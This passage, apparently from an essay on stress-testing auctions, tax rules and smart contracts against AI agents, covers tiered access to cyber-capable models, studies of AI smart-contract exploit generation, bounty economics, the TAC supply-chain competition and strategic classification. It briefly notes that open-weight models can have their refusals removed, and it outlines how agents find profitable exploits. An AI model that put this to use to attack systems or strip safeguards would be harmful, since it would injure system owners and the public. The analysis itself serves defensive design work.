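Publicly available models refuse much of this work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its public models block most cybersecurity tasks because the skills that help a security team fix a flaw also help a criminal use it. Applicants who pass a check get fewer blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how much difference this made when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each.

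| Access | Who may apply | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | no application needed | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | teams that protect systems they own or maintain | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | internal and government attack teams, testing firms | 0 | 34 |

The underlying model is the same in every row, so a user's search power can depend on a permission as much as on the model. (A further tier, for organisations that test systems such as power grids, has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.)

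These rules favour designers over participants in one respect. Anthropic's public models will still look for flaws in source code that the user owns, and even Red Team members may test only systems they have authority to assess. A designer owns its mechanism, but a participant would have to lie about owning the code to get help attacking it.

Some defenders also get strong models early. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that organisations that maintain critical software could search it for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before similar abilities spread, which Anthropic expected to happen rapidly. By late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Between April and July the partners confirmed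 at least 129,000 flaws of all severities.

Finding flaws then stopped being the slowest step. Anthropic wrote in May that progress depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch what the models found. When it launched its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough. Early access for testing therefore helps only a designer who also has the staff to act on the results.

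All of these programmes concern software. A treasury that wants to check a tax bill has no obvious place in them. It may not need one, because asking a model for a profitable bidding strategy or tax plan is not a request to hack anything. An OpenAI model produced the tax strategy that Blair-Stanek and colleagues described in 2025. Delaying the release of a whole model, however, keeps it from everyone, including tax lawyers and auction designers.

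### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its refusals. The strongest are only slightly weaker than the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put their average lag since January at four months on its general index of ability. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and finds that they understate it by almost a factor of two.

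Designers and participants can all run open-weight models, so a designer who tests with anything weaker fails the access premise. A designer with vetted access to a closed model has a lead of about half a year over participants who rely on open weights. If a participant has that access and the designer does not, the designer is behind by the same amount. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a version of this problem from some security researchers, who say that limits on OpenAI's access tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

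### What a weaker agent misses

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) provides data for estimating how much coverage a designer loses by running a weaker model. Its system, A1, gives a language model tools for reading a smart contract's code and current state. The model writes an attack, A1 runs it on a copy of the blockchain, and the model revises the attack based on the result. An attack counts only if it makes a profit, so a plausible description of a flaw is not enough.

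Gervais and Zhou gave six models two runs each at 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025, with up to five attempts per run. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the contracts, and OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest of the six, succeeded on 23. The table covers the case where participants run o3-pro and the designer runs something else. Its overlap counts come from Gervais and Zhou's results for each contract.

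| Designer runs | Average cost per run | Flaws designer finds | Of o3-pro's 23, designer missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MoE (open-weight) | $0.03 | 8 | 15 | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | $0.10 | 10 | 14 | 39% |
| Both of these | $0.13 | 12 | 12 | 48% |
| o3 | $0.35 | 19 | 6 | 74% |
| All five models other than o3-pro | $1.07 | 21 | 5 | 78% |

A designer limited to the two open-weight models would have missed more than half of what the participants found. A designer limited to the five models below o3-pro would have done much better, partly because the weaker models found a few things that o3-pro missed. For example, o3-pro and o3 both failed on a contract called Aventa, which DeepSeek R1 and two Google models exploited.

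The same results show what happens when both sides have the same model. The first run of o3-pro exploited 18 contracts and the second 21, with 16 in common. Independent searches of 36 equally difficult contracts would have had only about 10 or 11 in common. But if the designer had the first run and the participants the second, the designer would still miss five of the 21 flaws the participants found, for coverage of 76 per cent.

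These figures are better evidence of the pattern than of the exact percentages. The sample is small, and human attackers had already found every flaw in it. The models may also have seen some of the attacks in training. Gervais and Zhou checked for this by blanking out the functions in eight contracts and asking the models to identify the flaws anyway. Most models failed on most of the contracts.

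A designer who tests with a weaker agent can also find an exploit but underestimate the damage. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, had several models attack the same vulnerable token, FPC, in simulation. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it drained every trading pool that listed the token. A designer with only GPT-5 would have found the flaw but estimated the possible loss at about a third of what a stronger agent could take.

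Participants may also have unequal access to strong agents, which can change the outcome even if the designer has the best agent available. In the bargaining game from *Profit is the Red Team*, the attacker earned far more against GPT-OSS-120B than against GPT-5.2. The attacker was always the same model, so the experiment does not show how much a weaker attacker would have earned. The result still suggests that a designer should simulate some participants with weak agents, because a mechanism that divides the gains fairly among equally equipped participants may let the best-equipped one take most of them.

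### Why a bounty hunter needs ten times as much

Gervais and Zhou also ask who can afford to search. In their model, attackers and defenders scan newly published contracts with the same tool at a cost of *c* per scan. A fraction ρ of the contracts have an exploitable flaw. Each side has an even chance of being the first to find it. An attacker who wins takes the exploit's full value *V*. A defender who wins reports the flaw and collects a bounty, which is a share *β* of *V*. The expected profit per scan is therefore

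attacker: ρ*V*/2 − *c*

defender: ρ*βV*/2 − *c*.

The attacker breaks even at a value of 2*c*/ρ and the defender at 2*c*/(*β*ρ). With *c* at $3, ρ at 0.1 per cent and *β* at 10 per cent, the break-even value is $6,000 for the attacker and $60,000 for the defender.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty, since both sides have the same agent. A bounty of half the exploit's value would narrow the gap to a factor of two. Changing the cost moves both thresholds in the same proportion. The assumed $3 is probably too low, because Gervais and Zhou report an average of $3.59 for a run of o3-pro, which would raise the thresholds to $7,180 and $71,800. They also acknowledge leaving out hardware and the time people spend checking what the agents report.

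The gap compounds because winners can spend their earnings on more scans. An attacker who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender who earns the $10,000 bounty on the same flaw can pay for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers will dominate unless bounties approach the full value of the exploits or defence becomes ten times cheaper.

This conclusion applies to bounty hunters, because the "defender" in the model is an outsider who loses nothing if the contract fails. An owner who would lose *V* has as much reason to search as an attacker who would gain it, and an owner who searches before launch isn't competing with attackers to find the flaw first. The last two rows of the table extend the model to owners, assuming that somebody would otherwise have used the flaw.

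| Who scans | What a find is worth | Chance of being first | Break-even *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | *V* | 1/2 | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter | 0.1 × *V* | 1/2 | $60,000 |
| Owner, after launch | *V* | 1/2 | $6,000 |
| Owner, before launch | *V* | 1 | $3,000 |

A designer who tests before launch can therefore justify a search at half the value an attacker needs. To estimate the effect of starting late, Gervais and Zhou compared A1's running times with how long real flaws had stayed open before an attack. They estimate that o3-pro would produce a working exploit in time in 46.5 per cent of cases if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and in 21 per cent if it started a week later. The attackers in the real cases did not have A1, so the time available is probably shorter now.

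### Scanning thousands of contracts or one

Xiao and colleagues measured the cost of such a search on live targets. From 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025, they kept the 2,849 that had public code, recent trades and at least $1,000 of liquidity. None had a known flaw. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each contract, in simulation.

Both models found the same two flaws, together worth $3,694. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also paid them out, so anyone could call it repeatedly and sell the tokens for about $2,500. In the other, a service for launching tokens never checked who was entitled to collect certain fees.

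Outsiders also found both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds in the first contract, an anonymous "white hat", a hacker who protects systems, recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents discovered the second flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so the total profit would have been $218. Losing the race for either flawed contract would have turned that profit into a loss. Nearly all the money went on contracts in which the agent found nothing, so the two flaws cost an average of $1,738 each to find.

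An owner needs to scan only their own contract, not all 2,849, which costs $1.22 for one run or $122 for a hundred. If every owner paid for one run, together they would spend as much per flaw as the scanner, since most would pay for a clean result. But each owner can compare this small cost with the full value their contract holds. If about 0.07 per cent of contracts have a flaw, as in this scan, an owner with $1 million at stake faces an expected loss of about $700, assuming that somebody finds the flaw and takes everything. That would justify several hundred runs.

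Repeated runs find fewer and fewer new flaws, as the two runs of o3-pro showed, because a flaw that one run misses is often hard for the next to find. A designer may also need many separate searches. At $1.22 each, the 800 searches that the seller needed to test one auction rule would cost $976. Searching an auction for flaws may well cost more than searching a short program, but even a hundred times that sum would be tiny compared with the $10.1 billion that the FCC paid television stations. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to stop designers of large mechanisms from matching participants. They could matter for a small charity auction or a town's parking rules, where participants also have less to gain.

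### What the 2026 results add

In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a test built on 120 smart-contract flaws that human auditors had reported. The best agent detected 45.6 per cent of them and exploited 72.2 per cent of a selected subset. The three firms concluded that finding a flaw was the main difficulty and exploiting it was comparatively easy.

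Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reran the test in March with 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, detected 47.5 per cent of the flaws. They then tried eight combinations on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release, so no model could have seen them in training. Claude Opus 4.6 again did best, detecting 13 of the 20 flaws for which it received a grade. But when five agents tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per attempt, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents mostly read code without settling on a plan, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the necessary steps in order.

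This could reassure a designer, who only has to detect a flaw while an attacker must also profit from it, but the advantage may not last. In *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system that was told the location and type of each flaw in advance wrote working exploits for 94 per cent of 104 contracts, though these came from a standard collection and may have been easier than live ones. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported OpenAI's claim that the new model had helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Linux is a different target, but the claim makes it risky to assume that agents still can't turn the flaws they find into attacks.

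The fresh attacks also varied widely in difficulty. All or nearly all of the agents detected six of the flaws, only one of the eight detected another five, and none detected four. The same model did not always do best, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools came second of 26 on the auditors' flaws and last of eight on the fresh ones. Most combinations had a single trial, so small differences in rank mean little. But a fall that large makes it hard to say which agent a designer needs in order to have one "as strong as the participants'".

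None of these scores penalises false alarms, though checking them costs the designer far more than running the agent. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 4,364 contracts that detection tools had reported as vulnerable, which found that about three-quarters were not exploitable. Requiring a working attack, as A1 does, removes most such reports before anyone has to read them.

AI companies now pay for some of the search. OpenAI's work on Linux cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. That comes to about $1,270 per flaw, or $2,040 per previously unknown flaw. OpenAI did the work for free, and Anthropic offers regular free scans to open-source projects. Both companies give this help to software that many people depend on, whereas a designer of auctions or tax rules would normally have to pay for their own search.

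### From code flaws to incentive flaws

Evidence about smart contracts is only a proxy for evidence about incentives. A contract that lets a stranger withdraw somebody else's fees has a bug, whereas the auction works exactly as written when buyer A drops its second bid. To find A's exploit, an agent must work out what B will bid and what each unit is worth to A, neither of which is in the code.

Smart contracts are also unusually easy to search for exploits. The rules are public, a simulator can reproduce them exactly, and the attacker's balance shows whether an attack worked. Tax schemes and bidding strategies are harder to test, because a tax scheme works only if courts accept it and a bidding strategy works only if rivals behave as expected.

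A1's results suggest that agents' success on code overstates how well they can exploit incentives. A1 did well on missing permission checks and general logic errors, but much worse on exploits that manipulate a token's own economics, such as shifting a trading pool's reserves through a long sequence of transfers in the right order and amounts. Of the cases in the sample, these most resemble strategic play within the rules. An agent that detects 65 per cent of code flaws may therefore detect a smaller share of profitable deviations in an auction.

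### Paying others to search

A designer without the right agents can pay people who have them. A bounty rewards whoever reports an exploit. In an audit contest, such as those run by Code4rena, independent auditors compete to find flaws within a fixed period. In a paid test network, the designer runs a trial version of the mechanism and awards prizes to participants who profit under its rules. All three bring in searchers with different models and habits, and the A1 results suggest that this variety is quite valuable. A test network can also attract the future participants themselves, who know things that no auditor could tell the designer.

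A searcher who finds something valuable may prefer to keep it secret. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, note that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A bidder has a similar reason to behave well in a rehearsal.

Suppose a participant finds an exploit that will be worth *V* to it after launch, and the designer offers a bounty *R* for reporting it now. If the participant stays silent, it gets *V* only if no rival reports the exploit first. With *n* rivals, each of whom independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Reporting is the better choice when

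*R* > *V* × (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If five rivals each report with probability 0.3, the chance that none of them reports is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. If the exploit is worth $100,000, the bounty must exceed about $16,800. The table gives the minimum bounty as a share of the exploit's value.

| Rivals | Each reports with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
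| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

In Gervais and Zhou's model, the usual bounty of 10 per cent would fail to induce honest reporting from a searcher with five rivals, each with a 0.3 chance of finding the same flaw, but would succeed with seven. Recruiting more searchers therefore lowers the bounty needed to induce honest reporting, as well as raising the chance that someone finds the flaw.

If the designer pays only the first person to report, the bounty has to be larger. Suppose each of the five rivals finds the exploit with probability 0.3 and every finder reports it. A participant who finds it then has about a 49 per cent chance of being the first to report, so the minimum bounty rises from 17 to 34 per cent of *V*. Paying everyone who reports before a deadline avoids this increase, but costs more when several people find the same exploit.

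### Why rivals may stay silent

The probability *p* is the chance that a rival both finds the exploit and chooses to report it. Each rival faces the same choice as the first finder. If all finders expect one another to report, reporting is sensible at any bounty above 17 per cent of *V*, provided the designer pays each of them. If they all expect silence, *p* is zero and finders will report only for a bounty above *V*. Between those levels, either expectation is self-fulfilling, and a designer who receives no reports cannot tell whether the searchers found nothing or are waiting.

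This calculation assumes that silent finders can all use the exploit. If only one can, as when a contract holds a single pot of money, each silent finder risks another using it first. With the same numbers, a silent finder wins about 49 per cent of the time, so a bounty above 49 per cent of *V* is enough to make reporting more profitable than staying silent.

Some rivals gain when somebody else uses the exploit, which gives them a further reason to say nothing. In the two-unit auction with *b* at 6, A's single bid is worth 2 to A and 6 to B. A bounty of 3 would persuade A, but not B, to report the exploit, even though B could never use it.

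In the same example, the designer can buy the exploit from its finder and still save money, an option that owners of smart contracts lack. When someone steals from a smart contract, the thief's gain equals the victim's loss, so a bounty large enough to persuade the thief to report the flaw may cost as much as the theft. A's exploit, by contrast, costs the seller 12 and earns A only 2, so the seller could pay A a bounty of 3, close the loophole and still be 9 better off. Where an exploit costs the designer much more revenue than it earns the participant, the designer can afford to pay the participant more than the exploit is worth to them.

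Auditors who cannot take part in the auction can be paid even less, because the exploit is worth nothing to them unless they can sell it to a bidder. But they do not know what A knows about B. A tax adviser, by contrast, can sell one scheme to many clients, so *V* is the total of all those fees, and a bounty based on what one taxpayer would save is far too small. The Shelter Check proposal deals with such cases by making disclosure compulsory.

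Reporting a flaw, unlike exploiting one, also requires a developer who can be reached. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of the first contract and got no reply, and they found no way to contact the developer of the second. The attacker took the fees four days later.

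## What happens once the rules are published

A pre-launch test ends when the rules take effect, just as participants start searching the final text. Models of mechanism design often leave out what happens next. *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik and Reeves, 2007), for example, uses a two-stage game that ends as soon as the participants have responded to the rule. A tax code, by contrast, stays in force for years, and participants can keep searching it with AI models that did not exist when the designer ran the test.

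The designer's risk grows with time alone, because participants' total effort *P* increases as they keep searching. In the earlier formula for the chance that participants find an exploit the designer missed, *P* appears only in the factor 1 − e^(−λ*P*). This factor approaches 1 as *P* grows, so participants eventually find everything the designer missed. Suppose the designer's tests find 63 of 100 equally hard exploits. Participants who match the designer's effort find 23 of the other 37, and participants who put in ten times as much find practically all of them.

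### How long a head start lasts

Better models speed this up. In their smart-contract study, Xiao and colleagues estimated that a given budget bought 3.4 times more exploits than it had six months earlier. If we treat that as the rate at which search gets cheaper, a designer who starts with *L* times the participants' search keeps the lead for

6 × ln *L* / ln 3.4

months. A tenfold lead lasts about 11 months and a hundredfold lead about 23.

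These figures make the designer's position look better than it is, because participants who search every month also keep what they find. If participants spend the same sum each month, the designer's test can be measured by how many months of that spending it would have cost at launch.

| Size of the test | One month's search matches it after | Participants' total search matches it after | The same, if search never got cheaper |
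|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months' spending | 11 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 100 months' spending | 23 months | 15 months | 100 months |

Making the test ten times larger delays the point at which the participants catch up by less than ten months.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the estimate comes from one kind of target over a short period and the trend may not hold. Progress could be slower on auctions or tax law, which are harder to search. On the other hand, a falling price leaves out exploits that no earlier model could have found at any price.

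### The rush on day 0

In one research tournament, the designers tried to patch rules that software agents had already learned to exploit. The Trading Agent Competition introduced a supply-chain game in 2003 in which six programs, each from a different team, ran rival computer makers for 220 simulated days. The programs bought components from eight suppliers, assembled PCs and sold them, and the most profitable program won. The organisers wanted entrants to work on problems such as scheduling, inventory and pricing.

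The formula for component prices undermined this. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues explain in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* that a supplier charged half the base price when all its capacity was free, and more as orders filled that capacity. Components were therefore never cheaper than on day 0, the first day of the game. Customers would pay between 75 and 125 per cent of the components' base price for a finished PC, so almost anything bought at half price looked profitable.

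In its first qualifying game, one program asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component. More programs adopted the tactic over the following weeks, though nobody mentioned it on the competition's message boards. Ordering heavily at the start made sense for each program but hurt all of them, because they committed to components before they knew how many PCs customers would want. In later simulations, each program that ordered heavily reduced the group's combined profit by $20.9 million on average, yet four of the six still did so in equilibrium.

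Estelle and colleagues had entered their own program, Deep Maize, and found a way to block the rush. Deep Maize requested 85,000 units of each component, or 170 days of output, from each supplier for delivery by day 30. No supplier could deliver that, but each reserved its capacity until Deep Maize replied the next day, so programs further back in the queue got no useful offers. The organisers had anticipated this trick and gave lower priority to later requests from programs that turned down offers. The penalty was weak because most programs depended mainly on day 0.

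The team expected to survive the first semi-final round without the tactic, so they held it back. When Deep Maize used it the next day, somebody in the chatroom asked "why we can't get hard disks?" The programs in that heat averaged a profit of $7.0 million each, while those in the other heat averaged a loss of $17.5 million. Across all the semi-final and final games, the difference was only marginally significant, but simulations supported it. Wellman, Estelle and colleagues (2005), in *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game*, concluded that blocking had raised profits for the whole field.

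### The organisers' fixes

For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing, divided the customer market into segments and introduced storage fees. *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* (Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman) reports that programs still ordered heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round. The organisers then raised the storage fee fivefold for the remaining rounds. Even so, day-0 orders were 14 per cent higher than in 2003, excluding games with blocking.

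The new prices stopped Deep Maize's way of blocking, which relied on accepting part of each huge order at a low price. A program called FreeAgent found another way to block. It blocked only the cheaper components and bought processors, which make up about half the cost of a PC's parts, on day 0 like most of its rivals. FreeAgent later paid high prices for the other parts, but some rivals had processors without the parts needed to use them. FreeAgent won the final with an average profit of $10.3 million. Deep Maize, whose team had introduced blocking a year earlier, lost an average of $5.1 million and ended up with about 12,000 unsold processors.

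Kiekintveld and colleagues then used simulation to test whether any storage fee would have worked. They ran copies of Deep Maize that differed only in how much they ordered on day 0, and looked for stable combinations at fees from zero to 200 per cent a year. They set a lenient target of keeping day-0 orders below about 22 per cent of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game.

Higher fees reduced early ordering, but each increase had less effect. At 100 per cent, the average fee in the tournament, early orders took up an estimated 33 to 50 per cent of capacity. A straight-line projection suggested that a fee of 320 per cent would meet the target, but in simulations at that fee, early orders still took up 30 to 37 per cent and the programs almost always lost money. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) concluded that no reasonable setting would have been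 likely to work.

A simulation like this could have shown the organisers that they were adjusting the wrong rule, but it would have been hard to run in time. The qualifying and seeding rounds lasted two weeks each, while the simulation took six months to run 2,670 games, which covered about a tenth of the possible combinations. It also could not have revealed FreeAgent's tactic, because the simulated programs could vary only the size of their day-0 orders.

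*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) reports that the organisers changed the suppliers' behaviour more deeply in 2005, which seems to have greatly reduced the rush. The fix took two redesigns, even though anyone could have spotted the flaw by reading the original pricing formula closely.

### Rules that people adapt to

Machine-learning researchers study a simpler version of this problem, called strategic classification. A designer publishes a rule for classifying people, and people change the traits it measures to get a better result. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes the rule, and a Contestant, who must spend money or effort to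 respond to it.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants can add up to two points to their score by gaming a test, and deserve to pass if their true score is at least 50. The Jury gets every case right by publishing a threshold of 52, but qualified applicants with true scores below 52 then have to game the test to pass.

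The threshold is right for only one level of gaming. Suppose AI agents now let some applicants add five points.

| Published threshold | Lowest true score that passes without an agent | Lowest true score that passes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 45 |
| 52 | 50 | 47 |
| 55 | 53 | 50 |

No single threshold is right for both applicants with agents and applicants without them. A threshold of 52 admits unqualified applicants with agents, and a threshold of 55 excludes qualified applicants without them. A designer who tested the rule before the agents existed would have chosen 52, which was the right threshold at the time.

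The Jury could instead learn the threshold by trial. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a Jury that knows neither the applicants' true features nor their costs of gaming, and revises its rule as they arrive. It compares the Jury's average loss with what the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight, would have lost given the gaming that rule would have caused. If the applicants come from a fixed distribution and the gap shrinks to zero, the Jury's rules converge on the best one. This result does not cover applicants whose agents improve every few months, because their distribution changes.

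Even a Jury with full information may not be able to compute the best rule. *Strategic Classification* proves that getting close to it is NP-hard in general, so researchers expect no efficient method to exist. For a natural class of gaming costs, however, the Jury can get as close as it likes. Because the global optimum is intractable, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve.

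### Who moves first

In the Jury's game the designer always commits first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on who adapts faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past it. If its owner retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, getting past the current filter is pointless. The spammers are in effect moving first, and must choose emails that will do well against the filter once it has been retrained on them.

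A designer who can respond that quickly has less need to predict exploits, but participants can manipulate the response. Ride-sharing drivers have sometimes logged off together until the app's pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, then logged back on.

Letting participants move first can still benefit both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' models, the designer predicts an outcome from features that people can shift. The table applies their formulas to a single feature that people can shift by up to 2 and whose best weight would be 1 if nobody shifted it. "Extra error" is the designer's average loss beyond unavoidable noise.

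| Who moves first | Size of the shift | Weight the designer gives the feature | People's gain | Designer's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When people move first, they hold back because a larger shift would make the designer put less weight on the feature. This takes coordination, since one person's restraint hardly affects that weight. In the model, the designer also cannot subtract a shift that everybody makes. If the designer could, they would make no extra error in either case.

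Zrnic and colleagues have in mind online platforms, which have the data and computing power to outpace their users. Legislatures are in the opposite position, because a taxpayer's agent can respond to a new statute long before the legislature can amend it. The legislature therefore has to move first, and any loophole it leaves stays open until the next amendment.

### Keeping the rules secret

If publishing the rules gives participants a target, a designer might prefer to keep them secret, as lenders do with credit-scoring formulas. A legislature can't keep a tax code secret, and bidders need to know at least how an auction picks the winner.

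Secrecy works if participants learn nothing about the rule. In the earlier example, applicants who don't know how the test works won't game it, so a hidden threshold of 50 sorts them perfectly. But people do find ways to learn about secret rules. When the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA kept its formula secret, campaigners collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer it. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that details of a rule can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. AI agents should make that inference easier, and KataGo's attackers were able to work by querying the program without looking inside it.

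The worst case for the designer may be when participants learn the rule almost perfectly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the designer's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. Suppose the designer wants to accept applicants with true scores of 50 or more, and sets the threshold at 52 because applicants can add up to two points. If they all believe the threshold is 51.9, those with true scores between 50 and 51.9 raise them only to 51.9 and fail. Those between 51.9 and 52 do nothing and also fail. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the real and imagined rules disagree about only 0.1 per cent of scores, but the designer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of applicants. It would have rejected none of them if it had published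 the threshold.

Small errors matter this much because people who game the rule raise their scores to just above the cutoff they believe applies. Applicants who suspected an error could aim higher, but someone with a true score of 50 can reach only 52. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes because of this effect would have passed under a published rule. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from.

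The price of opacity can also be negative, so secrecy is sometimes the better policy. But secrecy makes testing harder, because the designer can't assume that simulated participants know the rules, as they would if the rules were published. The designer also has to simulate what participants will believe about the rules, and those beliefs change whenever somebody shares a decision.

Designers can also publish a rule that includes chance, as Braverman and Garg allow. Suppose passing is worth the effort of gaming the score by two points. The Jury could announce that the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at a score of 49 to certainty at 51. An extra point then raises the chance by at most 50 percentage points, which is worth no more than the effort of gaining that point, so nobody gains by gaming. However, the rule produces some wrong decisions near 50. If agents make gaming easier,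 the Jury has to widen the range and accept more wrong decisions.

### One test or several

A designer with a fixed budget can spend it all before launch or save some for later, when the same money buys a stronger search. The better choice depends on how long the rules will last.

Suppose the designer can afford four tests. It can run them all at launch, or run one at launch and one every six months afterwards. Participants spend a tenth of the cost of one test on search every six months. The amount of search that a given sum buys grows 3.4-fold every six months for both sides. As in large software systems, easy exploits turn up first, and we can assume that each doubling of the two sides' combined total search reveals about seven new ones. The table shows how many exploits the participants find before the designer does.

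| Months since launch | One test at launch, none later | Four tests at launch | One at launch, then one every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

For rules that will last a year or less, such as those of a single auction, the designer should spend the whole testing budget before launch. By 18 months, spreading the tests out works better, and after two years it has let through about a third as many exploits as testing only at launch, for the same money. This advantage depends on search getting cheaper. If the price of search stayed constant, participants would be the first to find about 1.0 exploit over two years if the designer ran all four tests at launch, and 2.0 if the designer spread them out.

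The comparison also assumes that the designer may change the rules after launch and that every fix works immediately. Any delay in fixing the rules favours testing early, as does any harm that the designer cannot undo, since a later test may find an exploit only after somebody has used it.

Watching participants is a poor substitute for retesting. Deep Maize's team kept their best tactic hidden until they needed it, so the early rounds gave the organisers no sign of it. Retesting needs new searches for exploits as well as reruns of old ones. Deep Maize's original tactic would have failed under the 2004 rules, so if the organisers had only rerun it, they might have concluded that they had solved the blocking problem.

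### When a patch opens a new exploit

The 2004 fixes made one version of blocking unprofitable but left a strong reason to order early, so the programs kept searching for ways to order early. A patch can also create a new exploit, particularly if the patch depends on something participants control.

In the two-unit auction, the minimum price of 3 that kept buyer A honest stopped working when buyer B's value rose from 6 to 8. A seller who holds the auction every year might update the minimum automatically, setting it to twice last year's highest losing bid, minus 9, but never below zero. While B's value stays at 6 and both buyers bid honestly, the highest losing bid is 6 and the minimum stays at 3. If B's value rises to 8, the minimum rises to 7 the following year, which is enough to keep A honest.

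But B now has a reason to lie. B loses to A anyway, so it loses nothing by bidding 4 instead of 6, and the lower bid reduces next year's minimum to zero. A, which knows that B's value is really 6, then drops its second bid, and B gets a unit for free. B could never profit from lying under the original rules. It can now because the seller lets its bid affect the next sale, much as the ride-sharing app let drivers affect fares by logging off.

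A test that simulates one year at a time would not find this exploit, because B gains nothing from the lie in the year B tells it. The seller needs to simulate at least two consecutive sales, with the updating formula included in the rules.

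## What rehearsals with artificial participants have found

Radio spectrum auctions are hard to rehearse because they can run for dozens of rounds, and a bid in one round limits what the bidder may do in the next.

### A clock auction with learning bidders

Many spectrum sales are clock auctions. In each round, the auctioneer sets a price for each type of licence, and bidders say how many they want. If total demand for a type exceeds supply, its price goes up. An activity rule stops bidders from asking for more spectrum in total than they did in the previous round, and the auctioneer refuses any reduction in demand for a type that would leave some of its licences unsold.

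Sometimes several bidders want to give up licences at once and the auctioneer can accept only some of the requests. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of choosing which requests to accept. Their example has four small licences and one large one, and each small licence has 60 per cent of the large one's bandwidth. Bidders A and B have each been asking for three small licences. These have become expensive, so both bidders now try to swap two of them for the large one. Total demand for small licences is six and must not fall below four, so the auctioneer can accept only two of the four requested reductions.

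| Rule | Chance | A holds | B holds | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bidders in random order | 1/2 | 1 small, 1 large | 3 small | none |
| | 1/2 | 3 small | 1 small, 1 large | none |
| Single licences in random order | 2/3 | 2 small | 2 small | the large one |
| | 1/3 | as in one of the rows above | | none |

If the auctioneer handles licences one at a time, each bidder will probably lose one small licence. That frees too little bandwidth to qualify for the large licence, so both bidders end up with less than they wanted.

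d'Eon and colleagues trained artificial bidders by two methods to see how they would respond. The first method, related to the technique behind champion poker programs, keeps a separate record for every situation a bidder can face. The second trains a neural network. In 904 of 1,000 runs, the bidders reached a state where neither could gain by changing its strategy alone.

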